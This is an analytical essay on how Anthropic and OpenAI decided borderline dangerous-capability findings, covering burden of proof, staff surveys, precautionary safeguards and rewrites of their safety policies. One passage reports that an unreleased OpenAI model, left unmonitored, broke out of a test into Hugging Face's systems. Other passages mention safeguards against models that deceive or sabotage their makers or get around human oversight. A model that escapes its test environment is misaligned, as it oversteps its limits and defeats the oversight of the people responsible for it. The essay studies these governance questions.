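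The first result narrowly missed the threshold, and a score of about 0.68 would have been enough to reach it. The result also depended on the choice of control group. Dividing the published score for the earlier Claude Opus 4 trial by its reported uplift gives a control average of about 0.27, and Opus 4.5 would have scored 2.4 times as high as that group. But participants in the newer trial had four days instead of two, so Anthropic was right to use a control group that had the same amount of time. Setting the threshold in advance also made it harder for the company to move it afterward. Anthropic does not appear to have engineered the near miss, but the difference between 1.97 and 2.01 is too small to justify treating them as different findings.

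Anthropic handled a narrow result on the other side of the line differently. On a set of AI research tasks, Opus 4.5 scored 0.604, just above the 0.6 limit below which the company would have considered AI R&D-4 ruled out. Anthropic still decided that the model had not crossed the threshold, based on the staff survey and other impressions of the model. This is defensible, because the limit was meant only to rule a crossing out, so a score above it left the question open. But a test used this way can only clear a model, since a high score just leads to more discussion.

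The strongest sign of avoidance comes from the survey for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6. According to a commenter on *Smokey, This is not ’Nam*, who had read the system card but claimed no expertise, Anthropic asked 16 employees whether the model could probably replace an entry-level worker within three months. Eleven said no and five said yes or probably. The company then interviewed only those five again.

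If that account is right, Anthropic held unwelcome evidence to a higher standard. It may have thought that the five had misunderstood the question, and it makes sense to check surprising answers. But some of the eleven could have misunderstood it too. Interviewing a few people from each group would have taken little effort and made the company's conclusion more credible. The episode doesn't prove that Anthropic would have accepted the five answers if crossing the threshold had imposed no new duties on it.

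Outsiders can't easily check such judgments. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR concluded in its original review that the company's report did not adequately support this claim, though the risk may still have been low. METR noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the argument relied substantially on evidence the public cannot see, including the company's own research tests.

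### What the policies promise about testing

A developer has more room to make convenient choices if it promises little about testing in its policy. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 companies' policies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median overall score was 18% and the highest was Anthropic's 34%, and the companies' promises about testing varied widely.

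| What the policy should promise | Highest score | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation thorough enough to match what attackers could do | OpenAI, 90% | Anthropic and Microsoft, 75%; five companies, 0% |
| A regular schedule of tests | Anthropic, 100% | Naver, 90%; seven companies, 10% or less |
| Allowance for later improvements to a model, such as better tools | Anthropic and Microsoft, 50% | Seven companies, 10% or less |
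| Outside experts' input into the test plan | No company above 25% | |
| Outside repetition of the tests | Anthropic, 50% | OpenAI, 25%; in both cases optional |
| No interference with outside testers' findings | All companies, 0% | |

These scores measure companies' written policies, and a company may test more or less carefully than its policy suggests. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that scoring involves judgment, and Anthropic rewrote its policy two months later.

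A strict schedule can lead to rushed tests. In 2024 Anthropic finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline and said the extra time had improved the elicitation. It then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushing the work. That reason is plausible, but the longer interval also gave a model more time to improve between tests.

Most of the policies are vague about which test results would mean that a model has crossed a threshold. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less for setting numerical thresholds, and many used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful". Anthropic now states that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" about which tests it will use to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. This may be realistic, given how quickly its tests have become too easy, but it also means that employees may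 choose the decisive test after seeing how the model performs.

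## How the burden of proof settles doubtful cases

Many tests leave it unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold. The developer's response then depends on which side has the burden of proof. Under a rule-in standard, safeguards apply once the evidence shows a crossing. Criminal courts use this kind of standard and acquit the defendant when there is reasonable doubt about guilt. Under a rule-out standard, safeguards apply unless the developer can show that the model has not crossed the threshold. Regulators of new medicines use something closer to this standard, keeping a drug off the market while doubts about it remain.

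In the earlier model of the decision, a rule-in standard might require the judge to declare a crossing when its probability is above 0.9, and a rule-out standard when it is above 0.1. At any probability in between, the judge has to declare a crossing under the rule-out standard but can stay silent under the rule-in standard.

The burden of proof also affects how much a developer gains by not testing. Under a rule-in standard, a developer can avoid the safeguards by skipping the test. Under a rule-out standard, it has to run the test to avoid them, so it has less reason to skip it, though it still has an incentive to interpret the results as reassuring.

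### One set of results under two rules

In May 2025, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4 could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, an ability that would require ASL-3 protections. The company said most of its tests could only rule the ability out. Tests that could show a model had the ability were harder to run because they usually needed human participants.

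In one trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%.

| Evidence on Claude Opus 4 | Lines Anthropic had set | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Planning trial: score with the model divided by score without it | 2.8 or less: acceptable risk. 5 or more: significant additional risk | 2.53 |
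| Virology task 1 | Below 50%: ruled out. Above 80%: evidence of a crossing | 83% |
| Virology task 2 | The same | 72% |
| Three days of questioning by biosecurity specialists | None | Substantially more risk in some steps, but errors that would have stopped many attackers |

A rule-in standard would probably have left Opus 4 without the extra protections. Only one score was above its upper line, the ratio in the planning trial was about half of what Anthropic considered dangerous, and every participant's plan contained critical failures. Under a rule-out standard, the same results require the protections, because both virology scores were far above 50% and the specialists were worried.

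The planning trial's ratio of 2.53 was below the lower cutoff of 2.8, but Anthropic considered it too close to be reassuring. That was reasonable for such small groups. If the group without the model had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the ratio would have been 2.86.

Anthropic used judgment in applying the rule. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model released at the same time, scored 55% and 63.5% on the virology tasks, which was also too high to rule the ability out. The company noted that Sonnet 4 scored below the upper line, above which a crossing is ruled in, but scoring below that line does not rule a crossing out. Anthropic cleared the model mainly on other evidence, including a ratio of 1.70 in the planning trial and specialists' view that Sonnet 4 was clearly weaker than Opus 4.

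### Safeguards without a finding

Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections but did not conclude that the model had crossed the capability threshold that requires them. In a precautionary designation like this one, the developer treats a model as over a threshold because it cannot rule out a crossing.

According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic decided after its previous release to build these protections for its next leading model whether or not it had found them necessary. It wanted them ready before it might need them, and it expected to have to fix problems. It also reserved the right to turn them off if further testing showed that the model didn't need them.

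The protections were demanding but did not stop the release. Separate AI models, called classifiers, screened users' requests and the model's answers to block a narrow range of content, at first only about biological weapons. Early tests suggested that the classifiers would add "only moderate compute overhead". To make the model harder to steal, Anthropic also limited how much data could leave its systems and required two people to authorize some actions.

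OpenAI made a similar decision two months later about ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reported that this was the company's first launch treated as High for biological and chemical risk. In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached that level.

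The evidence was mixed. ChatGPT agent scored below the median expert on questions about fixing faulty laboratory protocols, and it did no better than earlier models on a virology test. But it correctly answered four of ten very hard biology questions that depended on searching the literature, compared with an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier model o3. Seven experts who each spent three to five hours with the model found that it answered questions about as well as a specialist. They also found mistakes that could set a semi-experienced attacker back by months.

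OpenAI justified its decision partly by arguing that its earlier models were already close to High, and that a series of small improvements could add up to a crossing even if none looked important by itself. This is a good argument against comparing each model only with the one before it, but it cannot establish which model crossed the threshold. *Risky Business*, an assessment by the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence.

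The precautionary designation then became routine. OpenAI used almost the same words for GPT-5, and in August 2026 it was "treating" two versions of GPT-5.6 as High for both biology and cybersecurity. The public can learn from that wording which safeguards apply, but not whether the company now has the evidence it lacked in July 2025.

### When the tests could no longer rule a crossing out

Anthropic faced a harder version of the problem in February 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6 and the threshold AI R&D-4. A model crosses that threshold if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. On a task to speed up code, the model achieved a 427-fold speedup with experimental software and a 190-fold speedup with the standard setup. Anthropic estimated that a human expert would need about 40 hours to reach 300-fold. On another task, the model made the training of a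 small language model 34 times faster, while the threshold for that task was four times faster.

Opus 4.6 still failed parts of two tasks, but Anthropic concluded that most of the tests could no longer help show that a model was below the threshold, and it planned to stop using them. It determined that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold mainly from a survey of 16 technical staff.

Anthropic's account of the survey confirms what the commenter on *Smokey, This is not ’Nam* reported. Of the 16 respondents, 11 doubted that the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic went back only to the five who disagreed, because several of them had given other answers that seemed inconsistent, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks. Anthropic reported that the five had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection, and gave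 the final count as zero out of 16.

METR later learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. It also found that staff could see from the survey's title and introduction that their answers would help decide whether the company could rule out the threshold, and that a heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording might lead people to understate what the model could do.

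A more basic problem was that the lowest available answer, "unlikely", covered every probability below 50%. An employee who put the chance of a crossing at 40% would have chosen the same answer as one who put it at 1%. Sixteen answers of "unlikely" would therefore show only that nobody thought a crossing more likely than not, while a rule-out standard needs evidence that a crossing is improbable. Anthropic had not set a passing score for the survey either. It expected a model over the threshold to get many "yes" answers, which helps to identify a crossing but is a poor basis for ruling one out. In practice, the burden of proof had moved to the employees who thought the model had crossed the threshold.

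In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz objected to Anthropic going ahead on the basis of a staff survey after its usual methods had failed. He still thought it was right to release the model with ASL-3 protections, but added that "the system for that has broken down". METR agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but relied on other evidence. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. Anthropic could not have had the evidence from public use at launch.

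The finding had limited practical effect because Anthropic still did roughly what a precautionary designation would have required. AI R&D-4 required ASL-3 security, which the model already had, and a written case explaining how the company had reduced the risk from a model with harmful goals of its own. Anthropic said it was in "a gray zone where clean rule-out is difficult" and prepared a report to meet the second requirement, while maintaining that the model was below the threshold.

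Later models made the judgment harder. By April 2026, Anthropic had rewritten its policy, and the new threshold was whether AI had compressed two years of progress into one. Claude Mythos Preview had improved faster than the earlier trend, which Anthropic attributed to causes other than AI speeding up its research. It judged that the model had not crossed the threshold, but "with less confidence than for any prior model". *Claude Mythos Preview*, an online summary of the system card, reports that one of 18 surveyed employees thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher. For Mythos 5.1, released in September, Anthropic still considered the risk from automated research low, and METR's outside testing was consistent with that.

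### Testimony about pressure from inside Anthropic

Holden Karnofsky worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea behind these policies. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite of its policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), a personal post published in February with the new policy, he wrote that Anthropic's risk assessment had been "subject to distortive pressures".

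Karnofsky was concerned with two thresholds above those that Anthropic had been treating as possibly crossed: CBRN-4, which covered substantial help to state weapons programs, and AI R&D-5, which covered a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. Company leaders thought there was a reasonable probability that models would cross them within two years. As he understood the old policy, declaring a crossing would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down on its own, which he thought could do extreme damage to the company and bring little visible public benefit. He described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to declare that safeguards would be strong enough.

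Karnofsky added that he did not think Anthropic had "actually made unreasonable calls", and his post does not identify a finding that the pressure changed. It is still the closest public equivalent in AI to the State Department's memos on Rwanda, since it shows that people judging the evidence had the consequences in mind. He was defending a new policy, which gave him a reason to stress the faults of the old one, but it does not flatter a company to admit that its safety findings were under such pressure. His assurance about the results deserves less weight than his report of the pressure, because people may not notice how such pressure affects them.

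His objection was partly about safety, since he thought pausing alone would be a mistake for the world as well as for Anthropic. Someone can therefore resist a finding for unselfish reasons, but the finding becomes unreliable in the same way if its consequences influence how that person reads the evidence.

A change to one of the weapons tests shows why this is hard to check. For the Opus 4.6 round of the virus-reconstruction trial, Anthropic lowered the warning threshold from an average of 4.5 critical failures to 1.8, which made a warning less likely. Anthropic said it had consulted experts and thought the new threshold better reflected how hard it is to turn a written protocol into laboratory work. People using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures, so the change made no difference to that model. Two months later, according to the online summary, the average for Mythos Preview was 4.3, which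 would have triggered a warning under the old threshold but not the new one.

Anthropic had published the change before the Mythos Preview result, and the expert advice may have been sound. The new policy had also redefined the thresholds, so the old line might not have led to a different finding. But anyone looking for the effects of pressure would want to see the internal discussion of this change.

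### The grey zone

Karnofsky uses the term "grey zone" for cases in which a developer can no longer make a good case that the risk is low but cannot make a convincing case that it is high. His main example is Anthropic's ASL-3 protections, which the company activated in May 2025 because it could no longer argue well enough that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after considerable effort that included a well-resourced randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

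A rule-out standard takes effect at the start of the grey zone, while a rule-in standard takes effect only at the end. If the zone lasted a few weeks, the choice would hardly matter, but Karnofsky expects models to remain in it for a long time. He now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single line that companies would reach early enough to prevent serious risk but late enough to persuade governments to act.

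The zone may be wide because the missing evidence is hard to get. A trial can measure how well people plan an attack on paper, but nobody can ethically ask them to carry it out. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it had a limited understanding of the people who might attempt one, partly because it lacked access to restricted information. The absence of an attack after release doesn't settle the question either, because the model may be less dangerous than feared, the safeguards may have worked or nobody may have tried.

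The nine months without proof should lower anyone's estimate of the risk somewhat, since a serious trial could have produced strong evidence and apparently did not. But they do not show that the precaution was unnecessary. Anthropic had the option to withdraw the protections and did not use it. In April 2026, the company still found it hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview had crossed the threshold for help with known weapons, and it kept safeguards at least as strong as before.

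### False alarms and late proof

A rule-out standard will produce false alarms. Suppose a developer estimates a 0.2 probability that each of five models has crossed the threshold. The standard requires safeguards for all five, though on average four will not have crossed. With the earlier figures, the safeguards cost 10 each, or 50 in total, and avert an expected harm of 100, so they are worth having even though most turn out to be unnecessary. If they cost 50 each, the total of 250 exceeds the expected harm they avert.

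Karnofsky also expects that if a company paused alone while it was still in the grey zone, others would mostly see it as "crying wolf". Competitors might find it easier to raise money and hire, and people might take the next warning less seriously. No leading developer had tried a long solitary pause on such grounds when he made this prediction, but the concern is reasonable. A warning based on a lack of evidence for safety is harder to explain to the public than one based on a demonstrated danger.

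A doubtful threshold also takes up effort. Karnofsky credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models harder to "jailbreak", or trick into getting around their safeguards. He doubts the company would have achieved this without the policy, but he is unsure whether it was worth the work. He thinks the push to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, may have taken attention from more ordinary security. Staff who find a requirement unreasonable may also meet its wording but neglect its purpose.

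The argument against a rule-in standard, which requires proof that a model has crossed a threshold before extra safeguards apply, is that the proof may come too late. The clearest proof that a model can help someone build a weapon would be a weapon built with its help, and a company cannot take back a model that someone has stolen. Anthropic observed that determining whether a model has crossed a threshold takes longer as the model gets closer to it. Under a rule-in standard, the public would be using the model without the extra safeguards while the developer was least sure about it.

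Late proof would be an even greater problem for automated research. In its Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic warned that AI progress could become so fast that the company's current ways of assessing and reducing risk would no longer work. A developer that waited for proof might then get it when least able to respond. METR pointed out that this could happen before full automation, for example if AI systems ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction of research.

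These arguments support applying safeguards in doubtful cases when the safeguards take fairly little money or effort and the harm would be hard to reverse, but they don't justify using the same low standard of proof for every duty.

### Why ASL-3 held and the higher levels strained

At ASL-3, Anthropic could follow the rule-out standard and still release its model. It had built the safeguards in advance, could remove them later and did not have to admit that the model was dangerous. Karnofsky thinks that a policy pushes a company most effectively when its goals are ambitious but achievable, and he considers protection against jailbreaks to be such a goal.

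Critics dispute how much protection this provided. One, commenting on Karnofsky's post, estimated that someone could jailbreak any current model with about ten hours of effort, which would hardly delay a serious weapons project. The critic had spent only about five hours on the question and acknowledged that the estimate might be wrong. *ChatGPT Agent: evals and safeguards*, an online review of that launch, makes a similar complaint about OpenAI's duties at its High level. It calls the required security standard "weak/vague" and argues that outsiders could not check a claim to have met it. If these critics are right, the rule-out standard worked partly because it required fairly little.

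The next levels required far more. People generally understood Anthropic's old policy to require protection against theft by state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do this in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the company's models so much that the effect would be similar. He cites a report by the research organization RAND, which found that the highest of RAND's security levels was not yet possible. The critic had told Anthropic employees the same thing for years and recalled that they mostly dismissed it, so the problem was foreseeable.

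In the earlier model, a duty that costs 50 and averts a harm of 100 is worthwhile for society only if the probability of a crossing is above 0.5, far higher than the 0.1 that a rule-out standard might use. If competitors would cause half of that harm anyway, a developer that pauses alone averts only 50. The required probability then rises to 1, so the pause would have no net benefit even if the crossing were certain. This is roughly Karnofsky's argument, and it depends on his view that competitors would carry on and governments would not respond. Someone who expected a pause to prompt regulation would put the averted harm much higher. Karnofsky also thinks that pausing alone could be right in some future circumstances.

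Anthropic's record fits two explanations. In May 2025, and again with the report on Opus 4.6, the company acted on doubt when it could manage the required steps. It may have been weighing precaution against the burden of those steps, as a sensible policy could allow, or it may have been readier to admit doubt when the burden was light. The evidence also differed between levels. People using Opus 4.6 did slightly worse in the virology trial than people using the previous model, which is a real reason to think Opus 4.6 was below CBRN-4. And burdensome requirements do not always stop a company from admitting doubt, since OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the company's most demanding level.

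Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite offers a partial test, because it removed the implied promise to pause unilaterally. If only that promise had been preventing a finding at the higher levels, one might expect the company to have declared a crossing soon afterwards. In June, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as able to help with known weapons but judged it below the threshold for novel ones. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, it judged Mythos 5.1 to be below that threshold too. The lack of a declared crossing suggests that at least some of the doubt was real. But the rewrite had changed the thresholds as well as the duties, and declaring a crossing could still have worried customers and regulators.

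## How duties are reread or rewritten as a threshold comes near

A developer can admit that a model has crossed a threshold and still avoid the consequences, because it wrote the policy that sets them. It can amend the policy or decide that the existing wording requires less than people thought. The US government could reinterpret the Genocide Convention but not rewrite it, and its lawyers read the promise to prevent genocide as applying only on American territory. In 2026 Anthropic rewrote its duties at the higher thresholds, while OpenAI first defended a narrow reading of its policy and later announced a rewrite.

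Making a duty less burdensome can make findings more honest. In the earlier model of the decision, the judge will then declare a crossing at a lower probability that it has occurred. But if the new duty does little, the declaration prevents little harm.

### Anthropic's duties before and after February 2026

Anthropic used to present its policy as a public promise not to build or release potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, dropped that language. The company then revised the policy four more times, most recently in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

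| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 | Later changes, to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | An implied promise to pause if safeguards for the next level were not ready | A promised delay only in two competitive situations | A statement that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases |
| Weapons help beyond the basic level | ASL-4 protections, never clearly defined but generally understood to include security against state-backed thieves | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses; advice to policymakers | A new definition of the threshold |
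| Automation of entry-level AI research | A written case that the company had reduced the risks to an acceptable level | No threshold at this level | None |
| Dramatic acceleration of AI research | Security against state-backed thieves, as for weapons | Ambitious security research, full logs of critical AI development, tests of the model's behavior, reports with outside review | Two new definitions of the threshold |
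| Sabotage by a model | No separate category | A description of the models' abilities, the monitoring and the risk | A new name |

The policy still includes strong security against states, but as a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic also removed nuclear and radiological weapons from the policy, along with references to cyber operations, which it had been assessing without making them a formal category. GovAI notes that the new policy did not explain these removals. It suggests that Anthropic may have come to think these risks are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

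The old duties always had exceptions. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. A footnote in the second version added a much broader exception. If another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, and would then make the case for regulation to the US government. According to GovAI, Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards that it could weaken if rivals had weaker ones, but under the new policy it starts with more modest safeguards and promises to strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

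### The promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for accelerating research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. It must then make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, and delay until it can do so or loses its lead. In the second, Anthropic has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. Anthropic must then match their precautions before going ahead.

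Neither promise applies if rivals are close behind and at least one of them is careless, which is the case Anthropic had in mind when it rewrote the policy. The policy also sets a rule-in standard for delay, so Anthropic isn't obliged to wait if it can't tell how advanced its rivals are or how well they protect their models. Evidence about rivals' unreleased models is especially hard to get, and Anthropic concedes that it will often not know whether one of these situations applies.

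Third, if a competitor adopts a much better individual safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily by delaying anything.

The incentive to avoid a finding has therefore weakened at the research threshold, but it hasn't gone away. Declaring that a model is highly capable could still oblige Anthropic to delay the model or to give outside reviewers a report it would rather keep private.

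In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky considers both the benefits and the risks of the promises about competitors fairly low, and sees the promises as a way to signal intentions. He did not want a stricter rule, such as pausing unless rivals are known to be careful, because it could force the company into a costly pause that nobody thought was a good idea.

### Thresholds that moved after the rewrite

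Anthropic has also changed what counts as a crossing. Under version 3.0 of its policy, a model crossed the novel-weapons threshold if it could significantly help attackers, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, make weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. On May 26, 2026, the test became whether the model could stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists, perhaps hundreds, throughout the design and use of a new weapon. The weapon's potential damage now only has to be comparable to that of COVID-19.

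The following month, Anthropic judged Claude Mythos 5 to be below the new threshold but warned that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. That warning was close to the wording of the threshold Anthropic had just replaced. The model might have crossed the old threshold, depending on how destructive the weapons could have been.

Anthropic said the change made the threshold "better track the threat model of concern". This explanation has some merit, since "significantly help" could describe almost any model that knows a lot of biology. The timing looks bad, but the company avoided little by changing the definition, so its motive for doing so to escape the duties was weak. Crossing the threshold would have required it to extend ASL-3 protections to more uses and to advise policymakers, which is far easier than defending a model against a foreign intelligence service.

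The research threshold has become more complicated. In version 3.0, a model crossed it if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. The July version explains doubling the rate of progress with an example. If computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, the combined gain is ninefold, so double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a year. Anthropic has to compare the observed or expected rate with both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help.

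In July the company added that it would not declare a crossing if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if it estimated that progress would be dramatically slower without AI tools. It reasoned that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, while a steady trend may simply continue. Under this definition, a great deal of automation could occur without a declaration if other sources of progress were declining. However, models would also cross the threshold if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

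The July version also loosened one of the new duties, less than five months after Anthropic adopted it. Version 3.0 had promised unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic now has to show the unredacted reports to at least 200 employees, and gives the rest a lightly redacted version. It cited its growth and the sensitivity of some of the information. This matters because Anthropic had presented wide internal circulation as a check on its redactions, with employees able to object if the public version left out too much.

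### Why Anthropic changed the policy

Anthropic's official reason is that the risk depends on what every developer does. If one pauses to build safeguards and the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. It thinks the best solution would be for third parties, probably backed by regulation, to decide which developers must justify the safety of their systems and whether their arguments are good enough.

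Karnofsky puts more weight on the policy's design. He argues that a commitment is useful only if the people making it can foresee the circumstances in which it will apply. If they guess wrong, it can push a company into the wrong action or take up effort that would reduce more risk elsewhere. He also says the old duties put pressure on the company's risk assessments. He expects a Risk Report to be easier to write honestly because it has no standard to meet and only describes the risk, "whatever it is".

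The new policy lets Anthropic conclude that the risk is high and proceed anyway. Anthropic promises to say so when it thinks a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if the risk the model adds looks small compared with that from rivals' models. If Anthropic uses that comparison to justify going ahead, it must also discuss what it knows about its competitors, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

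One alternative was to keep the old policy until a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, then openly use the escape clause. Some people hoped this would alarm the public. Karnofsky thought the evidence of danger would probably still be ambiguous, so other companies would instead learn that they could drop a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient, with little objection. He preferred to make the change early and on principle. He says he began pushing for it in February 2025, so the decision wasn't a sudden reaction to one model's test results.

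### The case against the change

The most serious objection is that people had relied on the promise. One commenter on Karnofsky's post recounts more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees told them that the policy bound the company. The commenter says employees often dismissed or insulted people who predicted that Anthropic would revise it. They call the change "a meaningful breaking of a promise" but praise Karnofsky for having been clear and consistent. Karnofsky points out that the policy always allowed revisions, but accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

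GovAI's researchers argue that breaking a promise to pause would have attracted scrutiny and perhaps regulation, and that keeping it would have been a credible warning. In their view, a report in which a company calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies deployment will not get the same reaction. They also worry that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding anything in return. They think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or board approval before deploying models above a certain level.

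GovAI nevertheless ended up more positive than it began. If Anthropic had kept its promise to pause, it would have fallen behind. If it had kept the promise but planned to use the escape clause, it would have had a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. GovAI preferred that Anthropic change the promise openly. It also valued the Risk Reports, partly because they cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, and noted that Anthropic had not lowered any existing protection. Its main reservation about the replacements was that Anthropic sets its own goals and grades its own progress.

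This disagreement depends heavily on whether Anthropic would have kept the old promise. Suppose a strong duty places a burden of 50 on society and averts a harm of 100 if the crossing is real, while a weak duty places a burden of 2 and averts a harm of 10. If the probability of a crossing is 0.8, the strong duty has an expected net benefit of 0.8 × 100 − 50 = 30, and the weak one has 0.8 × 10 − 2 = 6. If the company is certain to carry out the weak duty, the strong one is better only if the chance that the company would carry it out is above 6/30, or one in five. GovAI's researchers already thought a pause was unlikely, which is one reason they minded the change less than others did. Someone who had believed the employees' assurances would reasonably mind it much more.

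The calculation leaves out the work a company does to avoid having to pause. Karnofsky credits the old policy with forcing useful work on jailbreaks, and he hopes the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of achievable goals, will have a similar effect. Anthropic says it will try not to make the goals easier merely because it can't meet them, but the goals are not hard commitments.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and California's SB 53

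OpenAI's dispute in February 2026 was about what its existing policy meant. The company had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that was the first it treated as High for cybersecurity. It had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level but could not rule it out.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without misalignment safeguards that its own framework required at High. These safeguards protect against a model that pursues goals its makers did not intend, for example by deceiving them or sabotaging their work. OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require the safeguards only when a High cyber rating came with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI considered the safeguards not yet required because its tests and its experts' judgment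 indicated that the model lacked that ability.

The reading has some basis, since a model that can't act alone for long has fewer chances to do damage on its own initiative. But OpenAI explained it publicly only when the rule would otherwise have applied, and it had written the ambiguous sentence itself. It also applied different standards of proof to the same model. Doubt about cyber capability was enough to trigger the safeguards against misuse, while on autonomy OpenAI relied on indirect tests to conclude that the other safeguards were unnecessary. The critics argued that these tests could not establish that the model lacked the ability.

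That summer, a different, unreleased OpenAI model broke out of a test and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Constantin reported that nobody had been monitoring it, because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do. The incident shows how underestimating what a model can do on its own can leave it without necessary protections, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI misread its framework in February.

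The complaint had legal weight because of SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. The law requires large developers of frontier models to publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, but it does not set capability thresholds itself. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A developer may change its framework, but it must publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

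OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating, and no public ruling appears to have settled which reading was right. A $1 million fine would matter far less to OpenAI than an official finding that it had broken its commitments.

SB 53 turns a company's own promises into legal duties, which makes them harder to ignore but also makes precise promises riskier to write. Lawyers will tend to prefer a promise of safeguards "appropriate to the risk", which a company can almost never clearly break, to a promise of a particular safeguard at a particular level. A company that foresees trouble can also amend its framework before a release. The law limits this somewhat by requiring a framework to address set topics, including how the company decides whether a model has reached a dangerous level, and by prohibiting the developer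 from making materially false or misleading statements about the risks.

Anthropic and OpenAI now each keep a separate document for their legal duties. In its own policy, Anthropic refers readers to "separate compliance frameworks" for its duties under SB 53. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published three months after the Codex complaint, covers models the company has released. It also covers some models used internally, where the risk is that they might get around human oversight. OpenAI says its older Preparedness Framework also includes internal practices that "go beyond current legal requirements".

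The separation has an innocent explanation, because Californian and European rules define risk differently and a single policy that followed both would be hard to read. But the separation may leave the most demanding promises in a document that is harder to enforce. No evidence shows that either company separated the documents to make those promises harder to enforce, and a court might still treat a voluntary policy as part of the framework.

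### OpenAI's rewrite with its highest level in view

OpenAI reserved the right to weaken its duties well before any model came near the Critical threshold. Its April 2025 framework allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

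These conditions, particularly the public announcement, make the clause stricter than one with no conditions, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. This kind of clause could also let a single bad release lower the standard for every developer, if each needs to be only slightly more careful than the least careful one.

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite the framework. It did not rely on this clause, but cited the Hugging Face breach and early evidence that its model Astra might have reached Critical for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* noted that most of the framework dated back to 2023 and that models were now approaching or reaching levels the framework's writers had only imagined.

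According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI began slowing Astra's development on August 7, as its existing framework required, and announced its rewrite of the framework 11 days later. Rewriting the rules just as the top level comes into view looks suspicious, but OpenAI had already acted on the old rules, which counts in its favor.

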